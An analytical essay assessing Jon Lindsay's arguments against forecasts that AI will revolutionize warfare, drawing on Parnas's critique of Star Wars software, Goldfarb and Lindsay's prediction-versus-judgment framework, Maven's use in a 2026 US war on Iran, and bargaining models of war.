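# Jon Lindsay's case against the claim that AI will revolutionize warfare

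## The forecast of an AI revolution in war, and Lindsay's historical objection

Many officers, officials and technologists expect artificial intelligence to change war as deeply as gunpowder and the aeroplane did, and to give a large advantage to whichever country masters it first. Jon R. Lindsay, an international relations scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disagrees. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated and more dependent on their people, and their wars to remain long and hard to settle.

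Lindsay came to the subject through computing and intelligence work. His CV (2026) lists two Stanford degrees, in symbolic systems and computer science, then seven years on active duty as a US Navy intelligence officer, nine more in the reserve, and a doctorate in political science from MIT in 2011. As a reservist he served with a Navy SEAL unit in Iraq's Anbar province in 2007–8, and he wrote a chapter about that deployment in his 2020 book, *Information Technology and Military Power*. According to the book's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the chapter describes a unit that excelled at raids and undervalued the slower work of understanding the people around it. Much of his writing about AI since then expresses the same worry.

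His main texts on the subject are these:

- *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), a book about how forces use computers and networks in practice, with cases running from the Battle of Britain to American drone operations.
- A Brookings Institution paper (November 2020) and an article in *International Security* (2022), both with the economist Avi Goldfarb, on why cheap machine prediction makes good data and human judgment worth more.
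- *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), which holds most of the historical argument.
- *The More Dismal Science* (2024), a short paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, in print since 2025, on AI and bargaining between states.
- *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an attack on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of thinking.
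- An article of March 2026 for The Conversation, *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*.

### What the proponents expect

A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, doctrine and organization that makes older ways of fighting obsolete. The 1990s version of the idea relied on sensors, precision weapons and digital networks. King (2023), in *AI At War*, a review of recent writing on the subject, judges that this earlier revolution made new kinds of operation possible but did not remove the uncertainty of war.

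Proponents of an AI revolution in war argue first that machines could speed up combat. A force in combat repeatedly observes, interprets what it has observed, decides and acts. If machines shorten that cycle enough, the faster side will always be acting while its opponent is still responding to the previous move. Proponents also argue that machines could greatly enlarge a force. An air force needs years to train a pilot but can copy software at once, so a state could deploy autonomous weapons in quantities that no human force could match. King quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who fears that small armed quadcopters could hunt down the men of a city and leave its buildings intact. Finally, a government that sends machines forward loses fewer of its own soldiers, so it faces less opposition at home to fighting.

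Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, argues in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that together these gains ought to favour whoever is ahead. The four battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and institutions, and King quotes him as saying that countries that lead in them "will have a major advantage in AI power." In King's account, the advantage comes largely through intelligence, as the leader knows more about its adversary and wastes less force. Scharre puts the United States ahead in talent and China far behind in chip production, but China has 900 million internet users and few legal limits on what the state does with their data.

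Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has made a similar case, including in a 2024 article with General Mark Milley, "America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future". Lindsay cites both men in *The More Dismal Science* for the view that the nations best able to harness AI will gain a major edge over their rivals. He calls this the input theory, in which more data, more computing power and better algorithms produce more military power. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, also warned of threats beyond the battlefield. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* (The National Interest, 2022) quotes its warning that AI was "deepening the threat posed by cyber attacks and disinformation campaigns" from Russia, China and others.

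The forecast has grown bolder since. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and bring an "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought and the future of war." Proponents can now also cite military operations. Lindsay's article for The Conversation repeats a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI.

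The forecast combines three claims: AI changes how battles are fought, AI decides who wins wars, and states are therefore right to race for it. The first can be true even if the others are false. A thousand targets in a day is good evidence that AI changes battle, but it does not yet show who gets what they wanted from the war. Lindsay often points out that the United States had the more advanced forces in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its aims. He adds that gunpowder and aviation helped only states that rebuilt their doctrine and defence industries around them, and that some of those states lost their wars anyway.

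The case for an AI arms race is harder to refute than Lindsay sometimes implies. Showing that AI does not decide wars would weaken it, but a government that doubts AI will be decisive may still race as insurance, because losing a war would be worse than wasting money.

Lindsay accepts much of the claim about battle. He and Goldfarb wrote in The National Interest that AI "will provide many tactical improvements in the years to come." He objects to inferring victory from those improvements. It is unclear how many people make that inference without qualification. In the summary that opens Grauer, Biddle and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-9* (2021), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin found the 2020 book's target something of a paper tiger, an idea with few dogmatic adherents. Scharre, for example, counts institutions among his four battlegrounds, and King reads *Four Battlegrounds* as a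 retreat from the killer robots of Scharre's earlier *Army of None*. Lindsay and Scharre do disagree, but less than Lindsay and Zweibelson.

### Fifty years of waiting

Lindsay's historical objection is that people have expected automated war for more than 50 years, and it has not arrived. War at machine speed, he writes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, "is just 10 years away, and it always will be." In his footnotes, he traces the expectation through books from Paul Dickson's *The Electronic Battlefield* in 1976 to Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie's *The New Fire* in 2022. Over the same decades, he argues, armed forces came to depend more on information systems, had more trouble coordinating themselves, and got stuck in longer wars.

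Some of the machinery was built. In Vietnam, a US system called Igloo White gathered intelligence data into a central computer, which helped direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines. Vietnamese decoys often fooled the system.

Lindsay explains the pattern by arguing that information technology creates work. Weapons with longer-range sensors and faster strikes produce more information to sort. Sorting it takes more computers, which need people to run them, repair them and argue about what their output means. He therefore treats AI, cyber security and network-centric warfare (the doctrine of linking sensors, commanders and weapons by computer) as parts of one long "informational turn" in military practice that began well before AI. On this view, the sensible forecast is that AI will continue the pattern, bringing some useful applications and making military organizations larger and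 more complicated.

This history of unkept promises leaves out the promises that engineers kept and everyone then forgot about. Lindsay's list of older automation in The Conversation includes homing torpedoes, heat-seeking missiles, and air defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome, which have long had fully automatic modes. Those worked, and hardly anyone now thinks of them as "military AI". In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas described how this happens. If AI means getting computers to do what previously took human intelligence, then a problem stops counting as AI once people understand the program that solves it.

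### Parnas and the missile shield

Parnas is also Lindsay's main source. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", aimed to build a system to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight, with computers managing the battle because people would be too slow. Parnas sat on the panel that advised on the computing. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had no objection to weapons research as such. He resigned on 28 June 1985, and the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation letter became *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

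His argument starts from a difference between software and most other things engineers build. A bridge or an amplifier behaves continuously, so a small change in input causes a small change in output, and engineers can test a few points and infer the behavior between them. A program has an enormous number of separate states, too many for anyone to examine, and a tiny change in input can put it in one that nobody has checked. Programmers cope by trial and error, releasing a program when the rate of new mistakes has dropped to a level managers will accept and fixing it while people use it.

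A missile shield would have made trial and error impossible. The software had to tell warheads from decoys, and only the attacker would know what either looked like. Parnas pointed out that engineers need to know these characteristics to write the recognition algorithms, decide how often the sensors should sample, and filter out noise. An enemy could change some of these characteristics on the day of the attack. The enemy could also destroy part of the network, so the designers could not know which sensors and computers would be running.

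No one could stage a nuclear attack to test the system, either. The armed forces tested even minor changes to aircraft software on the ground and then in flight under near-battle conditions, and bugs still turned up in combat. In other wars, people had fixed those bugs on the spot. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and people in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A war against incoming missiles would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for such repairs.

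Parnas considered AI as a solution and rejected it. The expert systems of the day used rules of thumb collected from human specialists, which he found inconsistent and incomplete. He also doubted that anyone alive could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there might be no specialist to supply the rules.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed in a note of July 1985, *Computing for SDI*, arguing that no law of computer science stops people from verifying even the most complex programs. An official panel, the Eastport Study Group, was also more hopeful in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). Parnas had an answer to McCarthy, and it is the best argument in the essays. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write a trustworthy specification for the missile shield because too much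 of it concerned an enemy's secrets. Parnas had also complained that the proofs he had seen covered programs of under 500 lines. Better tools were always likely to overcome that limit, but they could not supply the missing specification.

Lindsay thinks the example applies broadly. Parnas expected 20 years of research to change nothing, and the present state of ballistic missile defence suggests to Lindsay that 20 was far too low. But the shield was an extreme case, because it had to work almost perfectly the first time, with no rehearsal. Most of the AI that armed forces use can be tried many times. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to sift drone video by computer. King, drawing on Scharre's book, reports that Maven had a system that detected 38 classes of object by that July, and that special operators were using it against ISIS before the end of the year. Iron Dome faces repeated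 rocket attacks, and its engineers can correct it between them. Parnas's own reasoning implies that automation should improve under such conditions.

He therefore gave Lindsay a strong argument against leaving machines to operate alone in a war nobody has been able to practise. This is narrower than an argument against an AI revolution, but it fits Lindsay's larger view, since the missile shield lacked people with the time to repair it.

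### Who gains from the forecast

The last of Parnas's essays is about money. People had told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the programme to continue anyway because it might fund good research. He wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none had built battle-management software. Parnas himself gave up a fee of $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

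Lindsay argues more generally that a contract for an AI system brings large gains to a few companies and the offices that sponsor them, which gives them a strong reason to promote it. The risks of a bad purchase are spread widely, so sceptics have less reason to organize. Few politicians can check the technical promises, and films about robot wars have already made such systems easier to sell. In the 2025 essay on AGI, he extends the charge to the AI companies. Morgan Stanley expects $3 trillion of investment in American data centres by 2029, and Lindsay sees firms profiting from both hopes and fears about AI. He also suspects that the safety rules some of them ask for would hold back smaller competitors. Weapons contractors and procurement offices can invoke the prospect of China or Russia winning the race.

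Even if all of this is true, the forecast may be true as well. A seller's motive to exaggerate is a reason to trust the seller's claims less, but it isn't evidence about the product itself. Some military services also have a motive to play down automation, because they are built around pilots or large ships. The incentive argument is strongest when there is little evidence beyond the seller's claims, as with a war between great powers that nobody has fought, and much weaker when a system has been in use for years.

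The argument from past disappointment is also flawed, because the failures of one kind of AI are weak evidence about another kind. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* itself concedes that machine learning performs impressively at translating text and recognizing images, where the older rule-based AI did poorly. Anyone who had predicted, after decades of poor machine translation, that it would stay poor would have been wrong, because the technique changed.

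Lindsay agrees that deep learning is different, but replies that "warfighting problems and warfighting organizations are as complex as ever." He thinks the old forecasts failed because of what war is like, which a better algorithm doesn't change. Wars are still rare, enemies still change their behaviour on purpose, and governments still disagree about what they are fighting for. This is a better argument than the one about receding horizons, and it hardly depends on the 50 years of hype. But it requires a reason to think that machines that learn will still fail to cope with these features of war.

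Parnas's obstacles are a fair test case, and some now look weaker than others. He imagined programmers arriving by helicopter to repair the software. AI systems can now write and debug code, and might patch a program in the middle of a short war. But the patch would have to handle decoys that nobody had seen before that morning, and the AI could check it only in simulation.

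## Why cheaper prediction makes data, judgment and organization matter more

Lindsay uses an economic argument to explain why he expects machine learning to struggle in war. He developed it with Avi Goldfarb, who had already co-written *Prediction Machines*, a book about AI in business. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) break a decision into four parts. Data provide facts about the world. Prediction uses them to fill in missing information, such as what an object in a photograph is or what will happen tomorrow. Judgment determines how much each possible outcome matters. Action changes the world, which produces new data. Officers know the same cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which orienting corresponds to prediction and deciding to judgment.

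Their everyday example is a rain forecast. A machine can learn from past weather to predict a 30 percent chance of rain, but whether you should take an umbrella also depends on how much you dislike getting wet (*W*) and how much you dislike carrying the umbrella (*C*). In decision theory, you should take it if *p* × *W* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of rain. At 30 percent, someone who minds getting wet five times as much as carrying the umbrella should take it (0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1), while someone who minds it only twice as much should leave it at home. A better forecast improves *p*, but each person still has to judge *W* and *C*.

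Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter, so butter is a complement of bread. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and judgment are complements of prediction in the same way. An organization that makes more predictions needs data to base them on, and people to choose what to predict and how to act on the results. They conclude that military reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

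Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for an exception to that conclusion. If people can write down in advance what to do about each possible prediction, one act of judgment covers thousands of cases and the machine can run by itself. This moves power to the top of an organization, where someone writes the rule. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, so an AI's developer could specify the treatment beforehand. But diabetes and depression need different treatment in different patients, so a doctor has to decide each time. An army that adopts AI should therefore see some decisions move up to headquarters and others spread among junior people.

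The boundary between prediction and judgment can shift. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay gives driving for a ride-sharing service as an example of a task that still needed human judgment. Software could choose the route and send the bill, but a person had to get through crowded streets. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in San Francisco when the paper came out in 2023. Much of what looked like the driver's judgment was prediction, plus some priorities that engineers could set beforehand.

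### Good data, clear judgment and war

The 2020 paper sorts military tasks by whether good data are plentiful and whether it is clear what the force wants. Goldfarb and Lindsay name each combination and give an example of each.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

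A clear goal is dangerous when combined with poor data. A weapon programmed to destroy enemy vehicles will attack a friendly truck just as efficiently if it misidentifies the truck as an enemy vehicle. In intelligence work, sensors collect more data than anyone can read, but that data may no longer be relevant when the mission changes, and a person has to notice when this happens.

The features of war that Lindsay blames for the failure of older forecasts also tend to make data scarce and judgment difficult. Wars are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and enemies use concealment and deception. Lindsay also distinguishes risk, where people know which variables matter and can assign odds to them, from the deeper uncertainty of combat, where they may not know which variables matter. Judgment is difficult because military services disagree about doctrine, political parties about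 war aims, and allies about which targets are legitimate.

Companies can use AI prediction more easily than militaries can. Amazon and FedEx, which Goldfarb and Lindsay mention in The National Interest, chose what to predict and then built their data collection to match. They also work within institutions, the shared rules, standards and procedures that make people's behaviour and data regular. Their customers mostly want the parcel to arrive, whereas an enemy who learns which pattern a military system relies on has good reason to break that pattern.

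Lindsay checks this argument against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. He finds all eight complicated in war, but some are much bigger obstacles than others.

One condition is that the task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, such as a picture into the name of an object. Lindsay says this is rarely the case in war, and cites Clausewitz's remark that Newton himself would have quailed at its algebra. He is right about campaigns, since nobody can list the inputs that produce victory. But the question "is there a missile launcher in this picture?" is about as well defined in war as in peace. Lindsay also recommends breaking military work into small tasks before asking what machines can do, and doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category. Applied task by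 task, this condition rules out automating a general's job but leaves a good deal of targeting open to machines.

A harder condition is that the pattern a machine learns should not change quickly. Lindsay notes the irony that if AI speeds war up, it undermines this condition. His historical example is the First World War, in which both sides kept inventing weapons and tactics on fronts that barely moved, and the inventions cancelled each other out until 1918. This is probably the most damaging of the eight conditions, because in war the enemy changes the pattern deliberately. Still, it affects some targets more than others. A country can put up decoys overnight but can't disguise every runway in a week. The outcome depends on whether a force can retrain its systems faster than the enemy can change its appearance, and Lindsay gives no general reason why the enemy should always be faster.

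Tolerance for error is the easiest condition to meet in war. Commanders expect some bombs to miss and some civilians to die, and they usually care more about finding a workable answer than the best one. But they can tolerate almost no error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Someone has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable in each case, and Lindsay counts that decision as judgment too.

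### Routine work, and the work that AI creates

Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best where a task is already bureaucratic, as in logistics, personnel, recruitment, medicine and some intelligence analysis. OODA Loop, a strategy website for business and security readers, quotes his advice to look at "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs" rather than killer robots. He expects the benefits to be limited even there. He and Goldfarb noted in 2022 that efficient resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined Ukrainian resistance.

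The forecast looks only half right, because the best-known American use of military AI has turned out to be finding and ranking targets rather than administrative work such as payroll. Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that this is intelligence and planning, which their grid assigns to people and machines working together. But "targeting error" appears in a different cell, and the grid has no independent measure of how good the data or how clear the judgment must be, so anyone can look at a success afterwards and decide that the data must have been good. That makes the grid hard to use as a theory that events could prove wrong, though it is a sensible checklist for a staff deciding what to automate.

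Goldfarb and Lindsay make a bolder forecast about organization. They say that each earlier round of automation shifted the strain to another part of the decision. Industrial armies mechanized action and made up for poor information by firing volleys or bombing whole areas. Digital sensors and guided weapons then let smaller forces hit precise points, but a force that drops one bomb instead of a hundred has to know much more about where to drop it. AI now helps interpret that information, and they expect the strain to shift next to judgment.

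In practice this would mean more staff work at every level. A junior soldier with an AI system has to ask whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it serves the mission. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this soldier should also be "a talented hacker", able to reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens. Units have to negotiate for data that other agencies hold, often under classification rules. Connecting more offices and allies creates more disagreement, because their interpretations and priorities differ. An enemy who knows the force depends on its data will try to corrupt them, so someone has to protect them. Lindsay describes any real software system as "a tangled mess of many loops", in reply to people who worry about automation and often ask for a "man in the loop".

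### Maven and Claude over Iran

The US attack on Iran in early 2026 tested these ideas on a large scale. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, about one every 86 seconds, with help from Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven.

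Maven's algorithms pick out possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and helped planners sort the information and set priorities. It also put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts, according to Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict research. Both are decision support systems, which give people information but do not fire weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in a briefing on 11 March that such tools sift "vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the briefing and reports a worry that this speed could leave too little room for human oversight.

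CSIS describes Maven's capabilities as "enabling a revolution in military intelligence and targeting." In an article for The Conversation, republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay argues that the United States could use AI this way only after decades of investment and experience. He emphasizes the special operations raids of the war on terrorism, in which American forces learned to find a person, plan a raid and use what they seized to plan the next one. Over the same years, the armed forces improved their procedures for combining intelligence sources, choosing among ways to attack, coordinating the services and assessing bomb damage.

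Those procedures were surely necessary, but we can't infer from that how much the software added. If roughly the same organization could strike only a tenth as many targets a day without Maven, then Maven made a large difference. The tenfold figure is an imperfect measure of that difference, because the number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had listed beforehand. A better test of Lindsay's view would be to give Maven to a force without those decades of practice. He would expect that force to get much less out of the software, and he is probably right, but we can't tell from the opening day over Iran.

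Speed is also no evidence of accuracy. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of the system. She reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that people in the corps identified a tank correctly about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Those figures are old by AI standards and should not be used to judge Maven's accuracy over Iran. A force might still want software that was less accurate than its analysts, because it could search far more images than they could and they could check what it found.

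On 28 February a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). In his March article, Lindsay put the death toll at about 175. He wrote that the evidence suggested a Tomahawk cruise missile and that a US intelligence failure could have been the cause, but he did not attribute the strike to AI.

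A mistake like this could arise in any of the four parts of a decision. An old file might list a school as part of the base next door. Software or an analyst might mistake the school for a barracks, an officer might accept too much risk to people nearby, or a missile might miss. Better image recognition would help with only the second of these. Lindsay also cites errors that predate the current technology, such as a US cruiser's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

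He applies the same reasoning to Gaza, where Israel used a decision support system called Lavender. He thinks lax Israeli rules of engagement probably did more to increase civilian deaths than automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. He may be right about the cause, but the rules and the software are harder to separate than he suggests, because a permissive rule does more harm when software can identify many more people to apply it to. This follows from Lindsay's own economic argument that judgment matters more as prediction gets easier, since bad judgment then does more harm.

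### Fewer people per target

The evidence that seems hardest to reconcile with Lindsay's argument comes from the same 18th Airborne Corps. In 2020 its commander, Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

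The gain came from a process that had been slow at nearly every step. Without Maven, people collected the data, processed them, asked for permission to fire, matched a weapon to the target and granted the permission, mostly by hand. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps had the further goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Split evenly among a cell of 20, that would be 50 decisions per person per hour, or 72 seconds each.

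The comparison with 2003 has limits. The corps built its record largely in exercises, where nobody was shooting back or trying to corrupt its data, while the older cell worked in a real invasion. The new cell could also match the older one's output while making more mistakes. A count of the people in a cell leaves out Palantir's engineers, the analysts who prepare the data and everyone who maintains the networks.

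Even so, a hundredfold difference is hard to explain away. Suppose an analyst spends nine minutes finding a target and one minute deciding what to do about it. If software takes over the finding, each target requires only one minute of human work, so the force would have to handle ten times as many targets to keep the same people busy. Automating prediction therefore increases total human work only if the number of decisions grows enough or running the system takes enough extra labour. CSIS's tenfold rise in targets would keep total human work the same in this example, but the corps would still need only about 200 people instead of 2,000 to handle ten times the targets.

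The drop from 2,000 people to 20 affects Lindsay's argument differently depending on what he means. If he means that people become more important, the argument still holds, because each of the 20 is responsible for far more than each of the 2,000 was, and a bad decision by one of them has wider effects. The argument is harder to defend if he means that armed forces will need more human work. In 2020 he and Goldfarb cited larger headquarters as a sign that judgment was spreading through the armed forces, and they expected it to spread further, but at least one part of a headquarters has shrunk dramatically. Some of the work that moved elsewhere may not stay with people either, because AI models can now do much of the reprogramming that Goldfarb and Lindsay assigned to their soldier-hacker.

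Other work has moved to people higher up. On 4 March 2026, during the war, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered a phase-out of the company's tools within six months. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Because of this dispute, a component in use in the main American targeting system now faced removal. In April, CSET's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) described a Pentagon push to make Maven a formal program of record and expand its use across the combatant commands. Lindsay predicted this kind of labour, and counting the people in a targeting cell misses the work of settling such disputes and moving whole commands onto shared software.

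## Why better performance in battle need not shift the balance of power

Even if Maven and its successors work as well as their supporters hope, Lindsay expects the enemy to adapt and fight differently. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues on economic grounds that an army that relies on AI also relies on data and judgment, so its opponents gain by damaging both.

Opponents can attack the data directly, by breaking into networks or feeding the system false examples. They can also do things the system has never seen, such as opening a new front or hitting a new class of target. Such moves also require human judgment. If an enemy parks its rocket launchers beside hospitals, better image recognition will find the launchers, but someone still has to decide whether to strike them, and allies may disagree. Lindsay expects opponents to push wars towards such dilemmas on purpose. A weaker side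 may also avoid battle and drag the war out.

But adapting also limits what a military can do. Troops who scatter to escape sensors find it hard to gather for an attack, and an air force that stays hidden isn't much use. Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest when the side with AI wants a lot from its enemy, such as surrender or a change of government. It is weaker when that side only wants to stop an invasion, because an army in hiding can't easily invade.

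### Machines and resolve

Lindsay's second argument concerns resolve, the willingness to accept losses in a fight. War settles disputes partly by revealing which side has more resolve. A government shows how much it cares about the outcome when it keeps fighting after losing thousands of soldiers. Sending robots doesn't show this, since the opponent can't tell whether the government chose them because they fight best or because it fears casualties.

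Lindsay expects the opponent to respond by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots or prolonging it. AI could then make battles safer for soldiers while making wars longer and worse for everyone else. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article that cites him, makes the related argument that people will remain the targets in a war between machines because human suffering does the most to change political will.

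Lindsay cites as evidence Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh's *The Drawbacks of Drones* (2022), a statistical study of US drone strikes and militant violence in Pakistan, which found that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. Lindsay calls this "consistent with" his mechanism. The finding can't support much more than that, because strikes that kill commanders also weaken a group's discipline, and violence may then spread to new places and victims without anyone trying to test American resolve.

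Other research on drones is more favourable to them. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore linked the same American programme to between nine and thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, which had suffered about 21 a month in the year before. Both findings could be true, because attacks could have fallen where the drones flew while attacks on civilians rose elsewhere. *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* studied the eighteen countries that had armed drones and associated drone programmes with significantly less terrorism between 2001 and 2019. But it measured terrorism in the countries that owned the drones, so it would not have counted Pakistani civilians killed in revenge for an American strike.

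This evidence bears only indirectly on AI, because people flew the American drones by remote control. But autonomous weapons, like remote-controlled ones, let an attacker strike without risking its own forces. The drones' targets were militant groups with few ways to retaliate, whereas a state under attack by machines would have more options, including attacks on trade.

A state that would lose little by fighting may also make more convincing threats than Lindsay allows. Amy Zegart's "Cheap fights, credible threats", which he cites, argues, contrary to his view, that such a state can keep fighting for years, so its enemy can't hope to outlast it. And a government with robots can still show resolve in older ways, such as stationing its own soldiers where an attack would kill them.

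### AI and the bargain before a war

Lindsay's 2024 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research treats resolve as part of a wider model that political scientists use to explain why wars happen. War destroys lives and money, so two well-informed governments should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The set of such deals is called the bargaining range. In this model, wars start when governments misjudge each other's power or costs, or don't trust each other to keep an agreement. Each has a reason to bluff about its strength, so neither believes the other's claims.

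Lindsay assumes for the sake of argument that AI makes armies fight better. He then points out that AI can change four things in the model: power, costs, demands, and uncertainty about any of them. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Lindsay.

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to A, so A will accept any share of 40 or more. Fighting is worth 40 to B as well, so B will let A have up to 60.

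| Change | A accepts at least | B offers at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | A deal is possible |
| AI raises A's chance to 75%, and B doesn't know | 65 | 60 | No deal exists |
| AI raises A's chance to 75%, and B knows | 65 | 85 | A can get more without fighting |
| AI cuts each side's cost to 2 | 48 | 52 | The range is much narrower |
| The prize becomes worth 200 | 90 | 110 | The range is half as wide relative to the prize |

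A has the same military advantage in the second and third rows, but it leads to a better deal only if B knows about it. A may have to hide its advantage, because many military uses of AI depend on surprise, and an enemy that learns about them can prepare countermeasures.

Lowering both sides' costs of war creates a different danger, since a smaller disagreement about who would win can then prevent a deal. At a cost of 10 each, A and B can disagree about A's chance of winning by up to 20 percentage points and still find a deal. At a cost of 2 each, the limit falls to 4 points. AI might instead lower A's costs and raise B's. If A's cost fell to 2 and B's rose to 30, the range would run from 48 to 80, and A could expect much better terms. Lindsay would reply with the argument about resolve: B may doubt that a state so careful of its own soldiers would keep fighting once B found a way to hurt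 it.

Lindsay concludes that the effect of AI on national security is indeterminate, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks better algorithms must produce better political results. But it doesn't follow that we can probably discount simple scenarios of Chinese military dominance, as he claims. If AI can have several different effects, one of them could be a large gain for whichever country leads. To rule that out, he needs the argument about adaptation, or evidence that leads in AI are small and brief.

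### The race for chips, data and talent

In the model, states might also have a reason to race even if Lindsay is mostly right. If A stays out and B's chance of winning rises to 75 percent, A's range falls from 40–60 to 15–35. If both race and neither gets ahead, each still has an even chance, but both have spent a great deal of money, and if AI has also made war cheaper, the range narrows to 48–52. Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, but together they end up worse off than if neither had raced.

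This depends on how much AI helps. If A lost only five points by staying out, its range would be 35–55, and waiting might be sensible. Lindsay and the proponents disagree largely about this number, and nobody has measured it for a war between great powers.

A race can also cause a war before either side has won the race. If B knows that A's chance of winning a war will rise to 75 percent next year, B can expect to keep at most 35 of the prize then, while fighting now is worth 40 to B. To prevent this war, A would have to promise not to use its future strength to reopen the deal, and B has little reason to believe such a promise.

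Lindsay calls the input theory "plausible but incomplete", and he grants that it has consequences. If governments think chips, data and talent produce military power, they will fight over them. He suggests that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, might make Taiwan more important to the United States. That would raise the value of the prize, as in the last row of the table. So the race for these inputs could make a war over Taiwan more likely even if AI turned out to be little use in fighting it.

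Proponents reply that a large enough lead leaves the enemy no time to adapt. Lindsay mentions the 1898 battle of Omdurman, where an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns destroyed a much larger Sudanese force. He treats such battles as outliers, because armies usually have time to copy a new weapon or find a way round it. This is a fair reading of history, but proponents expect AI to produce another outlier, and those who expect superintelligence expect an extreme one. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) makes a less extreme claim, that AI "strongly favors major powers over smaller rivals", other things being equal.

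They add that no state can safely wait to find out. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for Noema magazine, Arquilla harshly criticizes how the US Air Force uses AI. But he thinks rivals would exploit any country that held back alone, and he wants limits set by international agreement.

Governments may also race because they overestimate each other. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, the transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations panel, he says that his Chinese counterparts keep hearing how much AI the United States is using against Iran. They assume the United States will use AI everywhere, even in nuclear forces, despite American denials.

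### Iran after 13,000 strikes

The Iran war is the closest thing to a test so far, because one side had far more AI than the other. American and Israeli forces killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many senior commanders in their opening strikes on 28 February. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets with the help of AI. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the CFR panel that this took about 38 days, which is roughly 340 targets a day.

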